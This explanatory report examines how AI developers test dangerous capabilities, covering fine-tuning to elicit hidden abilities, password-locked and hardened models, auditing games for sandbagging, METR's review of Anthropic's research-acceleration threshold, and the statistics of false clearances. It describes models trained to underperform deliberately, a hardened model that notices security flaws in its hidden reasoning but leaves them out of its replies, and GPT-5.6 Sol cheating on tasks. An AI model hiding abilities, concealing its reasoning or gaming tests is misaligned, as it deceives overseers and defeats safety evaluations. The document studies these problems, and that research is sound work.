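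Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, warned that the company might be underestimating the worst risks because, without fine-tuning tests on its most advanced models, it could overlook misuse such as engineering a more transmissible virus. He praised OpenAI for committing to these tests, but said that if it wasn't following through, "the public deserves to know", according to Outsource Accelerator. OpenAI replied that no standard required steps such as fine-tuning, and that it followed best practices and documented them openly.

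OpenAI was right that no standard existed, but Adler was holding the company to its own promise. The card's wording makes it hard to tell whether OpenAI kept that promise. "Custom post-training" could mean the training that produces a helpful-only version, which OpenAI had done for o3-mini. It could also mean training aimed at a dangerous skill, but the only published result for that was on GPT-4o. OpenAI may have run other tests without publishing them, but that would make its claim of open documentation look weaker.

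Four months later, OpenAI published much more in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which covers models it had fine-tuned for biology and for hacking, as an attacker might. The card also mentions in passing that OpenAI had run benchmarks on a maliciously fine-tuned version of o4-mini, which it had released days after the Financial Times report. So by August OpenAI had done this kind of training on at least one recent closed model. The card does not date that work, so it could have come before or after Adler's criticism.

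### Worst-case training of gpt-oss

Wallace and colleagues tried to estimate the most harm a capable attacker could do with gpt-oss. They assumed a technically skilled group with a computing budget in the millions of dollars that could train an existing model further but not build a comparable one from scratch. OpenAI took the attacker's role, using its best in-house training methods. It left out AI self-improvement because it thought gpt-oss was too far below the High threshold in that area for some extra training to matter.

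These were the main results:

| Test | Result after the extra training | Yardstick |
|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions on biological threats | Rose from zero to above the expert level | Experts: about 20% |
| Multiple-choice questions on hands-on laboratory knowledge | About level with o3 | Agreed answer of experts: 80% |
| Finding errors in published laboratory protocols | Below o3 and below the experts | Median expert: 42% |
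| Finding errors in unpublished protocols | Below o3 and below the best experts | 80th-percentile expert: 36.4% |
| Professional-level hacking challenges | Small gain, within the margin of error | o3: three points higher |
| Simulated attacks on networks | 0%, unless given hints | o3: also 0% without hints |

Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and from giving the model a web browser. Neither did much for hacking, because the original model had not refused the challenges and browsing gave it information that helped only 4% of the time. OpenAI also tried other ways to raise the hacking scores, including training on successful solutions and having the model choose among several possible next steps, but none added more than four points.

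Many of the remaining hacking failures had little to do with hacking, as when the model misjudged time limits, garbled tool calls or abandoned promising ideas too early. Some of these look like spurious failures that a better scaffold might have fixed. Outside reviewers had recommended stronger scaffolding across all the tests, but OpenAI tried it only on some, expecting little further gain. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may have fallen short of the model's maximum capability because their scaffolds were simple and their training sets small.

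They also estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to reach a 75% success rate on the professional hacking set, which is probably too many for anyone attacking a live network.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that gpt-oss-120b had not reached High in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, even after this training. OpenAI then released the model. It had asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its methods, and it acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations, including 9 of the 12 they had marked most urgent. One change was to count refusals separately from other failures.

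This supports "not crossed" much more strongly than a test of the released model alone, though part of it depends on an earlier ruling. Wallace and colleagues judged gpt-oss mainly by comparing it with o3, which OpenAI had ruled below High. If OpenAI was wrong about o3, the comparison would repeat the error for gpt-oss. The margin below High may also have been small in biology, since OpenAI was already treating its next system, ChatGPT agent, as High there. The poor results on laboratory protocols are a separate reason to accept the ruling, because OpenAI could compare the model with human experts on those tests.

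Wallace and colleagues also tested a near-final checkpoint, which they considered similar in ability to the released one. The model card uses the released version, and the two documents disagree on one result. In the card, o3 had the highest score on hands-on laboratory knowledge, while in the paper the fine-tuned gpt-oss beat it by one point, a difference that hardly matters here.

### Grading elicitation on models with a known hidden ability

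Fine-tuning raised gpt-oss's scores in biology, but nobody knows how much ability it failed to reveal. To measure that, researchers need models whose true ability they already know, such as the password-locked models in *The Elicitation Game*, which showed a skill only when the prompt contained a password.

Greenblatt and colleagues introduced the method a year earlier, with models of about seven billion parameters, small by current standards. Without the password, the models imitated a much weaker model on programming, mathematics, multiple-choice questions and explaining mistakes in code. Fine-tuning on one good worked solution often restored most of the hidden ability on tasks with long answers. Restoring it on multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because each one contains so little information.

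The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. When they came from a mediocre model, the locked model ended up better than that model but often far below its own true level. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3, because the company fine-tuned the model on examples from an earlier Claude. The same problem will arise whenever a model is better at a dangerous task than anyone available to demonstrate it.

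Testers who have no good examples but can recognise a correct answer may use reinforcement learning instead. This often worked, but only if the locked model sometimes got an answer right by itself. In mathematics it almost never did, so there were few correct answers to reinforce.

In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter and colleagues made the ability harder to bring out. Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues note in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) that, on programming tasks, extra training brought out the ability in these models but prompting did not.

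In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a study by the British institute AISI with FAR.AI and Anthropic, one team made five models from a 70-billion-parameter model and trained two of them to hide abilities. A second team had 160 hours of staff time to identify those two by reading transcripts, prompting, and analysing the models' internal activity, and it judged only one of the five models correctly. With 80 more hours and permission to train the models, it judged two correctly.

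The second team was much better at bringing out the hidden abilities than at identifying which models were hiding them. Fine-tuning on a single correct answer from the same test restored both models to full performance. Training the models not to refuse did not help, which supports the point that a helpful-only version solves only part of the problem. Training them on tests where they were not hiding anything did not help either. Greenblatt and colleagues had found much the same, so a tester who trains on a harmless subject to avoid dangerous material may not bring out the dangerous skill.

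In 2026, Finke and colleagues built a model that was much harder to unlock. They used a 35-billion-parameter model that could find security flaws in short pieces of code, and trained versions of it to keep quiet about flaws that a weaker model would miss. The table gives the share of these hard flaws that three versions reported, on a test set of 51:

| Method of elicitation | Original model | Password-locked model | Hardened model |
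|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 71.2% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| One worked example in the prompt | 81.0% | 13.7% | 0.0% |
| Ten rounds of questioning by the weaker model | 76.5% | 39.2% | 0.0% |
| Brief training on unrelated conversations | 32.0% | 31.4% | 3.3% |
| Very brief training on the weaker model's answers to the task | 23.5% | 61.4% | 7.8% |

In its hidden reasoning, the hardened model identified the flaws about as often as the original did, but it left them out of its replies. A tester who saw only the replies to these prompts would have concluded that the model could not find the flaws.

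Eight times as much training on unrelated conversations raised its score to 40%, and training on the weaker model's answers also overcame the hardening with slightly more training than the brief amount shown in the table. Finke and colleagues designed the hardening with most of these methods in mind, so a method they did not anticipate might work better.

In the first column, the brief training on poor or unrelated material cut the original model's score by more than half. Fine-tuning can therefore lower a model's score, so testers should keep the higher of the two scores.

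### Hidden abilities and abilities nobody has drawn out

These experiments check the methods against a known answer, but a deliberately hidden ability may behave differently from one that nobody has yet drawn out. The hidden ability is probably easier to recover in some respects. Greenblatt and colleagues first trained most of their models to be good at the task, so the complete skill only had to be switched back on. A real model may have the parts of a skill but never have combined them, in which case one worked example may do very little. The small models that Greenblatt and colleagues trained to hide an ability from the start took two to four times as many examples to unlock.

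In other respects a hidden ability is harder to recover, because the hardened model had learned to resist its testers and an ordinary model hasn't. The hardened model's results are therefore more relevant to a developer that wants to deceive an auditor, or to a model that underperforms on purpose (known as sandbagging), than to a developer that simply did too little fine-tuning.

Most of the tests were also easy to grade because they had clear right answers, whereas judging a plan for a weapon takes an expert. The experiments don't measure what better tools would add. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), current tests are not yet good enough to rule out a given harmful capability.

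Researchers know that a password-locked model already had the ability, but when fine-tuning raises a real model's score, the training may have either revealed a skill or taught it. Taylor and colleagues saw this problem when training also raised the scores of some models that had no hidden abilities. The difference hardly matters for a model with open weights, because an attacker can run the same training and benefit either way. If the public can only prompt the model, counting a newly taught skill would overstate the danger, and the developer would have to look for a prompt that produces the same result without the training.

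## Anthropic's AI research threshold in late 2026

Most of the thresholds discussed so far concern what a model could do for an attacker, but Anthropic's AI research threshold concerns how fast the company itself is working. In the autumn of 2026, METR investigated this by testing one new model for ten working days before its release and by studying the company's internal data for eleven weeks. Anthropic ruled in August and again in September that it had not crossed the threshold. After METR's longer study came out, Anthropic said that it had.

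### What the threshold measures

If AI greatly speeds up the development of more AI, extreme and risky abilities could appear suddenly, before anyone has prepared for them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy therefore sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of its research. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a podcast episode from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Rodriguez describes this threshold as the point where AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.) By then, Anthropic plans to have made its models much harder to steal and to be monitoring everything in its own AI development.

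In August, according to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic said it did not yet believe that its research was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. Nobody can observe how fast Anthropic would move with the same staff and computers but no AI help. METR instead compared the company with its own past, which is easier to measure but mixes the effect of AI with everything else that has changed. The two comparisons can give different answers, as the figures below show.

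Testers can't settle either comparison by examining the model alone, however long they have. A model can do very well on research tasks while the company gains little, because staff still wait for experiments to finish or computers to become free.

### The rulings of August and September

METR (2026) had already found in May that Anthropic's February Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion about this risk. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR thought was uninformative because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. The argument also overlooked the chance that AI might speed research up substantially well before it could do all the work.

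Anthropic's next Risk Report, in August, covered its models as of 15 July and said that progress had sped up "by less than a factor of 2". Anthropic was less confident in this conclusion than before because models were reaching the top of its most concrete tests, which no longer measured further improvement.

In September, Anthropic began publishing a measure of how much of its AI research Claude does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "led" 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means that the model completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. The figure doesn't measure how fast the research goes. A team can hand over a quarter of its tasks and speed up only slightly if other tasks limit its pace.

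On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. Anthropic concluded in the system card that AI had not caused a sustained doubling in the company's rate of progress. Mowshowitz notes that, in the same card, Anthropic put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more.

The card also summarized METR's pre-release test. METR had asked whether using Opus 5.5 would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already dramatically accelerated it while the company was developing the model. METR tested the model's capabilities through Anthropic's API on five tasks, including a restricted version of a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible and a test of reasoning about conceptual arguments.

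These tasks are relevant to the first question but can reveal little about the second, which is about the company's recent history. METR had not intended the test to verify compliance with any threshold, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary, although METR approved the final text. METR takes no payment for such work, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, but AI companies give it access to models and free tokens.

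The summary was not an outside endorsement of Anthropic's ruling, though a reader could easily have taken it for one, since both appeared in the same card.

### Eleven weeks with the company's data

By then, METR staff had been studying Anthropic's internal data for almost six weeks. They saw scores for unreleased models, internal surveys, and records of training compute, staffing, and spending on AI agents. They also interviewed about 15 key employees. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR did not have unrestricted access to the unreleased models themselves.

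METR's main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number. METR compared how fast that number rose before and after October 2025. On 5 November, it reported that the number had risen 1.9 times as fast after that date, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. By this estimate, Anthropic had made about as much progress in the previous year as it would have made in two years at its old rate.

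METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It tentatively estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though it thought other causes had played a large part in late 2025.

The least reliable evidence came from informal staff polls. Employees using the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That was double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treated the answers as very weak evidence, partly because a faster employee does not make the whole company faster to the same degree.

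A claimed 12-fold gain from AI is compatible with a company that has not yet doubled its overall speed. Suppose AI makes half of a team's work 12 times as fast and leaves the other half unchanged. The team now needs 0.5 + 0.5/12 = 0.54 of the time it used to, so it works about 1.85 times as fast. With a sixfold gain on the same half, it would work about 1.7 times as fast, so doubling the gain on that half barely changes the total.

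### How firm the figure of 1.9 is

The estimate of 1.9 depends on which models and benchmarks go into it. These are the main alternatives:

| Analysis | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's index, with unreleased models (METR) | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 system card (Anthropic) | 1.7 |
| Range across different analyses of the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 |
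| With other companies' models included | 1.4 |
| Allowing for a jump from one large training run (Toby Ord) | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, but 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

Rodriguez reports that nearly every version of METR's analysis came out at around twice the old rate, so the result is probably more reliable than the range from 1.1 to 2.9 suggests.

The lower figures are open to question. Ord, a philosopher, points out that Claude Mythos came from a much bigger training run than its predecessors, and that such runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. If the line is steeper only because of that jump, it is weaker evidence about the speed of research. METR's finding on compute answers only part of this objection, because compute can grow steadily over the years and still produce gains in jumps. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that METR did not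 rely mainly on the benchmark scores, which were only the part of its case that Anthropic had let it publish.

Including other companies' models also lowers the estimate, to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic might have been catching up with its rivals, or that its models might have been less tuned to the tests. If Anthropic was catching up, its earlier rate was a poor baseline. METR listed an unusually low rate before October 2025 among the reasons its estimate might be too high. If that earlier rate was 10% too low, correcting it would reduce the estimate from 1.9 to 1.7.

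The estimate may also be too low. METR pointed to signs that some growth rates had risen further in recent months, and to cases where the index had risen more slowly than the models' real-world effect. But the index covers tasks with checkable answers, and the company may have sped up less on open-ended work.

If the 95% interval is read as a spread of probabilities around 1.9, there is roughly a 40% chance that the true figure was above 2. This calculation is crude and leaves out the disputes about method, but it means the published numbers could not support a confident ruling either way.

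### The redactions and the reactions

METR's full report ran to about 100 pages, but most of the key evidence is missing from the public version because Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information. Anthropic could not stop METR from disclosing that the report had been redacted or whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR said that much of this material had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine the evidence.

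Outsiders therefore have to trust METR on the two most important points: that AI caused most of the acceleration and that no obvious bottleneck will end it soon. METR is somewhat easier to trust because its team, according to Mowshowitz, had not expected to find much acceleration. Rodriguez reports that the redacted evidence made METR take the figure of 2 more seriously. Some METR staff on the project still disagreed with one another.

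On the same day, METR published a second document about the August ruling, its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models had been low, but thought it "plausible" that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR as saying that the public version of the Risk Report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

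After reading the report and Anthropic's policy, Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, writing that the company appeared to have already crossed the threshold. She was not one of the investigators and described the report as her colleagues' work.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads much of its safety work, did not contest METR's findings. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports him saying that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up research by an amount that was hard to quantify. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them because the details were commercially sensitive and could have shown other developers how to go faster, increasing the risks METR was worried about.

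That is a reasonable argument for hiding methods but a weaker one for hiding totals, such as how much research had sped up by some internal measure, though a competitor might learn something from those too. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had redacted too much but deserved credit for allowing the investigation. He suggested Congress subpoena the full report.

Ryan Greenblatt, a co-author of the work on password-locked models, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year and said he had been seriously wrong. Mowshowitz was not surprised by the result and thought that those who were surprised had ignored what the companies had been saying.

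### The new determination

McCandlish also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including where it stood under its policy. The company was then preparing to go public. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that it released the models Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November and amended its share registration the next day.

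According to Rodriguez, Anthropic says in its latest filing for the share sale that it has now crossed the threshold. It based this on the current speed of its research and what it expected from its next models. It had not said what it would do as a result, only that it was evaluating the implications.

The filing is not an admission that the earlier rulings were wrong. A company can cross the threshold between September and November, and part of the new reasoning concerns models that were not yet finished.

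### Whether the earlier rulings were false clearances

Rodriguez reports that METR got a speed-up of 1.97 when it ran Anthropic's private numbers. If that figure holds for the July models, Anthropic's August claim of "less than a factor of 2" was literally true. But nobody can measure the speed of research to within 0.03, and a reader of the public report could not have guessed that the company might be so close to 2. Anthropic would have been more accurate to say it could not tell whether the speed-up was below 2.

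The answer also depends on whether Anthropic's current speed is compared with its earlier rate or with the rate it would reach now without AI. If Anthropic is working at twice its earlier rate and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, it would be working at 1.2 times the earlier rate without AI. AI therefore makes it 2/1.2 = 1.67 times as fast as it would otherwise be. On that reading, the company had not crossed the threshold even in October. With the same 80% share, it would have to reach about 2.7 times its earlier rate before AI had doubled its speed.

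This calculation wrongly assumes that AI gave no help before October 2025. If AI had already made the earlier work 20% faster, then without AI the company would now be working at 0.83 + 0.2 = 1.03 times the earlier rate, and the speed-up due to AI would be about 1.9. Anthropic could therefore be well short of the threshold or almost at it, depending on how much AI helped in 2024 and 2025, which the public evidence cannot settle.

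The September ruling has a similar weakness, because an estimate of "at least 1.5" is a lower bound and cannot rule out a doubling. The word "sustained" gives the ruling some support. METR thought that causes other than AI had mattered a lot in late 2025, so AI had been the main driver for less than the full year. The ruling was poorly supported, but nobody has shown that it was false. The arguments for and against the threshold having been crossed in July are about equally strong.

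METR needed Anthropic's records and staff to learn how fast the company's research had been going. More days with Opus 5.5 might have raised its scores on the five tasks but would not have told METR this, so the ten-day test did not cause the problem. Access to the records and staff let METR give an estimate in November that it could not have given from the September test. That access does not explain why METR's figure was higher than Anthropic's, because Anthropic had all the data from the start.

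The choice of models explains at least part of that second difference. METR says its figure is 1.9, rather than the 1.7 in the Haiku 5.5 card, because it included newer, unreleased models. Three of them are what METR calls Model 2, whose training ended in July, Model 3, whose training ended in August or September, and Model 4, whose training ended in September or October. A chart of only public models leaves out a company's best models, which are also the most likely to be speeding up its research.

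The effect of leaving out models is hard to separate from the effect of time. When Anthropic published the Opus 5.5 card, Model 2 was finished, Model 3 was finished or nearly so, and Model 4 may still have been in training. If Anthropic left out Model 2, it did so by choice, but it may have been unable to include Model 4. Without new models, the passing weeks would have changed the estimate little. If progress had averaged 1.7 times the old rate for eleven months, it would have needed to reach 4.1 times the old rate in the twelfth to raise the average to 1.9. Fitting a line to the scores gives late results more weight than a simple average does, so the required rate would be lower, but still high. Anthropic could separate the two effects by recalculating the index as it would have stood on 22 September, with every model that existed that day.

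If Anthropic did cross the threshold in July, it took about four months to acknowledge this, and the promised safeguards were not formally due during that time. Some monitoring was already in place. In August, an automatic monitor checked every action by the roughly 30,000 AI agents on Anthropic's most-used internal platform and blocked about one decision in 47,000. Security against theft is harder to improve quickly, and Rodriguez wants Anthropic to make it strong enough to stop the world's best-resourced hackers, as the company had said it would.

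## How much a low score proves

Anthropic's estimate of its research speed was so close to the threshold that a small error could have changed the ruling. Most low scores leave more room than that. How much room a developer needs depends on how the separate errors add up:

measured score = ability under good use − checkpoint shortfall − elicitation shortfall + inflation + chance

"Ability under good use" is the score a skilled and well-resourced user would get out of the released model. The checkpoint shortfall is the number of points lost by testing an earlier snapshot. The elicitation shortfall is the number lost through refusals and poor prompts, tools or budgets. A short test has no separate term because it leaves faults unrepaired, which increases the elicitation shortfall. Inflation is anything that raises the score without raising the danger, such as test questions the model saw in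 training. Chance can raise or lower the score. The developer normally clears the model if the measured score falls below the cut-off.

### Two small errors that clear a dangerous model

In a hypothetical example, a developer gives its model one attempt at each of 100 hacking tasks and treats a score of 50 or more as a sign of danger. With good elicitation, the released model would solve 55 on average, which is above the threshold. But the developer tests an earlier checkpoint that garbles some commands, and it uses a generic scaffold. Each fault lowers the average score by four points. Either one alone would leave the average at 51, but together they lower it to 47, so the developer will probably clear the model.

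The table adds chance to the example, treating each task as an independent coin toss with the same odds:

| Set-up | Average score | Chance of clearance with 100 tasks | Chance of clearance with 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No faults | 55% | 13% | Under 0.1% |
| One fault | 51% | 38% | 25% |
| Both faults | 47% | 69% | 97% |

A bigger test helps a lot if the set-up is good. If the developer tests an early checkpoint with weak elicitation, a bigger test nearly guarantees that they will wrongly clear the model, because extra tasks reduce random error but don't correct the underestimate those two faults cause. The developer would also see a narrow margin of error and feel more confident in the result.

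Errors can cancel out. If some of the answers had leaked into the training data and added five points, the model would average 52 and the developer would probably catch it. But this isn't reliable, because the size of a leak doesn't depend on how faulty the scaffold is.

### What "not crossed" is worth

A model that scores low may still have crossed the threshold. The probability depends on how likely a crossing seemed before the test, and on the test's sensitivity (the share of dangerous models it catches) and specificity (the share of harmless models it clears).

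Suppose 300 of 1,000 models have crossed the threshold, so a model has a 30% chance of being dangerous before it is tested. A test with 50% sensitivity and 95% specificity catches 150 of the 300 and wrongly clears the other 150. It also clears 665 of the 700 harmless models. Of the 815 models it clears, 150 are dangerous, or 18%. If the test caught 90% of the dangerous models, it would clear 695 models, and only 30 of them, or 4%, would be dangerous.

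Passing the weaker test therefore lowers the chance that the model has crossed the threshold only from 30% to 18%, though a company may present the pass as a clean result. The three testing practices make a pass weaker evidence by lowering the test's sensitivity. In the invented example with 100 tasks, the developer would catch its dangerous model 87% of the time with a good set-up and 31% of the time with both faults.

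The estimated chance of a crossing before the test matters as much as the test. If it was 10%, a low score on the weaker test lowers it to 6%. If it was 60%, the same score lowers it to 44%. Each new generation of models is more likely than the last to be near the threshold, so a company that keeps using the same tests will get less reassurance from the same low score each time.

A second test helps only if it can go wrong for different reasons than the first. If two tests each had 50% sensitivity and 95% specificity, their errors were independent, and a model scored low on both, the chance that it had crossed the threshold would fall from 30% to about 11%. But if both tests used the same early checkpoint in the same scaffold, a broken tool would affect both scores, and the chance would stay near 18%.

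A short series of runs with no successes is weaker evidence than it looks. If a model fails all ten runs, its true success rate could be as high as 26%, because a model with that rate fails ten times in a row about 5% of the time (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025), a paper on good testing practice, proposes as an example threshold code that spreads through a network and causes damage 10% of the time. Ten failures can't rule out a 10% success rate, and doing so with the usual 95% confidence takes 29 failures in a row.

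OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes tests of ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and run programs. One test was a simulated attack on an online retailer, with 30 attempts in each configuration. No model succeeded without being given part of the solution as code. The true success rate may well have been zero, but 30 failures are also compatible with a rate of up to 9.5%. At that rate, an attacker who could try 12 times would get in about 70% of the time.

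OpenAI also warned that its margins of error can be too narrow when a model nearly always fails and has had few attempts. It calculates them by drawing repeatedly from the results it already has. If all ten attempts failed, every draw is a failure, so the method gives a range from 0% to 0%.

### A lower bound where the ruling needs an upper one

OpenAI therefore made a serious admission in the o1 card when it said that its danger tests give only a lower bound on what a model can do. It cited limits on prompting, training and scaffolding. It also said that people who use a model for weeks or months might be affected in ways its studies missed, and that graders can score only certain kinds of task. Mowshowitz quoted the passage, agreed with it, and pointed out that anyone deciding whether a model is safe needs an upper bound.

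OpenAI's answer in the same passage was to release models step by step and watch how people use them. That can catch an ability the tests missed, as long as the model runs on OpenAI's computers and the first person to find the ability doesn't use it to cause harm. It can't help with open-weight models, and it adds no support to the earlier ruling.

Such rulings rest on what *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) calls an "inability argument", the claim that a system is safe because it crosses none of the capability thresholds. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. The paper predicted that early safety cases would rely on inability arguments, which it said developers could already reasonably make. It also predicted that these arguments would stop working because models would eventually cross the thresholds.

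An inability argument can work if the developer shows both that the model scored low and that no realistic user could beat the testers by more than a certain number of points. Developers often leave out the second premise. With a score of 20 and a gap of at most 15, the upper bound is 35, which is below a cut-off of 50. Without a figure for the gap, the score doesn't establish an upper bound. Gringras and Salahshoor similarly argue that a claim about what a model can do, with no account of how the testers elicited it, is only a claim about one test configuration.

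Sometimes a developer can calculate the most that one of these errors could have lowered a score, and this is easiest for refusals. When OpenAI decides whether a model has crossed a biology threshold, it counts refusals and deliberately vague answers as successes, according to its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). On one test of hands-on laboratory knowledge, GPT-5.2-thinking had refused or held back on 30% of the questions, which made it look weaker than its predecessors. Counting those answers as correct gives the highest score the model could have had without refusing. This method doesn't work for a broken tool or a missing round of training, because nobody knows which failures those caused.

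### Margins and early warnings

The most common way to cover an unknown gap is to put the cut-off well below the level that would be dangerous. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, explains that because developers can't test constantly, they choose test results that should show up while a model is still some distance from the threshold. They measure that distance in months or in "effective compute", meaning training computation adjusted for better algorithms. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* likewise advises testing both at the critical level and within a margin of it.

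The margin has to cover the shortfalls and bad luck together. With both faults and 100 tasks, the invented developer would have to set its alarm at 34, 16 points lower, to have a 95% chance of catching a model that would score exactly 50 if tested properly. This would cause false alarms. A model that would score 42 if tested properly, and so is harmless by the developer's own definition, would set off the alarm slightly more than half the time.

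Anthropic's first policy, of September 2023, relied on such a buffer to absorb improvements in elicitation after a release. If Anthropic learned that a deployed model could pass the danger tests with better elicitation, it would stop offering the model to new customers and check existing uses for serious risks. Because of the buffer, it expected that it would rarely have to withdraw a model altogether. A 2024 revision called for a routine check of whether six months had passed, or effective compute had more than quadrupled, since the last full assessment. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy, and version 3.4 took effect in July 2026.

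A model's distance from a danger threshold, measured in compute, can shrink without new training. The 2023 comparison of low-cost improvements estimated that some helped as much as using 5 to 20 times the original training compute. A better scaffold alone could therefore improve a model more than the fourfold compute increase that was supposed to trigger a new assessment.

Margins worked best when models were far from every threshold. A member of Anthropic's staff defended one early clearance by conceding significant under-elicitation but arguing that the thresholds were too distant for better elicitation to reach. That argument was sound while scores were very low, but no fixed margin is safe for long. AISI found that larger token budgets raised scores more with each model generation, and GPT-6 Astra's scores on the same puzzles differed by 37 points between two harnesses.

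### Treating a model as over the line when tests can't exclude it

In January 2025, Buck Shlegeris predicted in Transformer that inability arguments would fail within a year. In biology they failed after six months, when OpenAI released ChatGPT agent on 17 July 2025. OpenAI treated the model as High in biology and chemistry, although the company had no definitive evidence that it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. An OpenAI employee quoted by Fortune (2025) thought that releasing the model without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible".

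The evidence was mixed enough that a developer who wanted to clear the model could have justified doing so. The model scored below the median expert on a test of finding errors in published laboratory protocols, and no better than o3 on hard virology questions. The experts who used it for a few hours each thought that inexperienced people would still need practical skills, and that its mistakes could set even people with some experience back by months. But they also thought it gave graduate students a large advantage. SecureBio found that it answered four of ten very hard literature questions correctly, while o3 averaged one and a half.

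SecureBio's test also produced low scores for a reason unrelated to biology. Partway through, the product apparently changed. It stopped carrying out long chains of searches and calculations and began answering after a single short step, often of about 15 seconds. Its scores on two sets of questions fell below o3's, so a team that read only the totals would have concluded that the new model was weaker.

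OpenAI made the ruling because its previous models had already been close to High. Each recent improvement looked minor, but together they could take a model over the threshold. This reasoning guards against a weakness in earlier rulings such as the clearance of o1 for hacking, which rested largely on a comparison with o1-preview. If five rulings each accept a gain of three points, they accept fifteen points in total. OpenAI gave the same justification for GPT-5 the following month. *Risky Business*, a commentary from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, recommended this kind of classification to other developers.

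Cybersecurity followed in February 2026, when OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High because it could not rule out that the model was. Three months earlier, it had ruled GPT-5.1-Codex-Max below High but expected models to cross the threshold soon. OpenAI had studied past cyberattacks that did severe harm and found that each one required three skills: finding advanced weaknesses, automating a whole attack, and working consistently. It had one test for each skill, each with a "canary threshold", and GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three. OpenAI called this necessary but not sufficient for a High rating, because its practice networks have no active defenders and contain less clutter than real ones.

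The rule is cautious about models that pass every test but lenient when a model narrowly misses one. Suppose a model that really is High has a 90% chance of passing each test, and the tests are independent. It would pass all three 73% of the time, so more than a quarter of such models would have at least one low score. OpenAI's advisory group also looks at other evidence, which may catch some of these models. But the previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, missed High because it was not consistent enough, and it scored 87% on the consistency test against the new model's 90%. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the gap is about three successes in 102 attempts. If that test kept the older model below High, the two rulings differed because of a gap that chance could easily produce.

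Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called GPT-5.3-Codex "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity", according to Fortune (2026), but in the system card OpenAI claimed only that it couldn't rule out that the model had reached that level. The difference doesn't affect the safeguards, which OpenAI applied either way, but it matters a good deal to anyone using the ruling as evidence of what AI can do.

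A precautionary ruling is the best answer to Mowshowitz's objection, because the developer no longer needs an upper bound. But developers will be more tempted to wait for firmer evidence before giving a Critical rating, which can halt development, than before giving a High rating, which only adds safeguards. They also have not extended the approach to every area. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) treated all three models in that family as High in cybersecurity and in biology, but still relied on an inability argument to rule that none had reached High in AI self-improvement.

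### Scores that are too high

The self-improvement ruling is hard to check because the best independent measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in the family, depends on how cheating is scored. METR estimated a time horizon of about 11 hours when it counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. Even the lower figure is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40 hours. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the lower figure would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, which was already several months old, and behind Claude Mythos.

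Counting a stolen answer as a failure can make a model look weaker than it is, because the model might have been able to solve the task itself. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. The model's true ability probably lies between the two resulting scores, but they are too far apart to settle whether it crosses the danger threshold. METR also believes that the wording of prompts and task instructions affects how often a model cheats, so the scaffold can change these scores too.

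METR therefore relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend. In the earlier arithmetic, METR had a low starting probability and a test that barely changed it. This approach is reasonable, but it would fail in the case that matters most, a sudden jump above the trend. METR also concluded only that Sol had not reached Critical. OpenAI ruled that Sol had not reached High, which is a stronger claim because High is the lower level.

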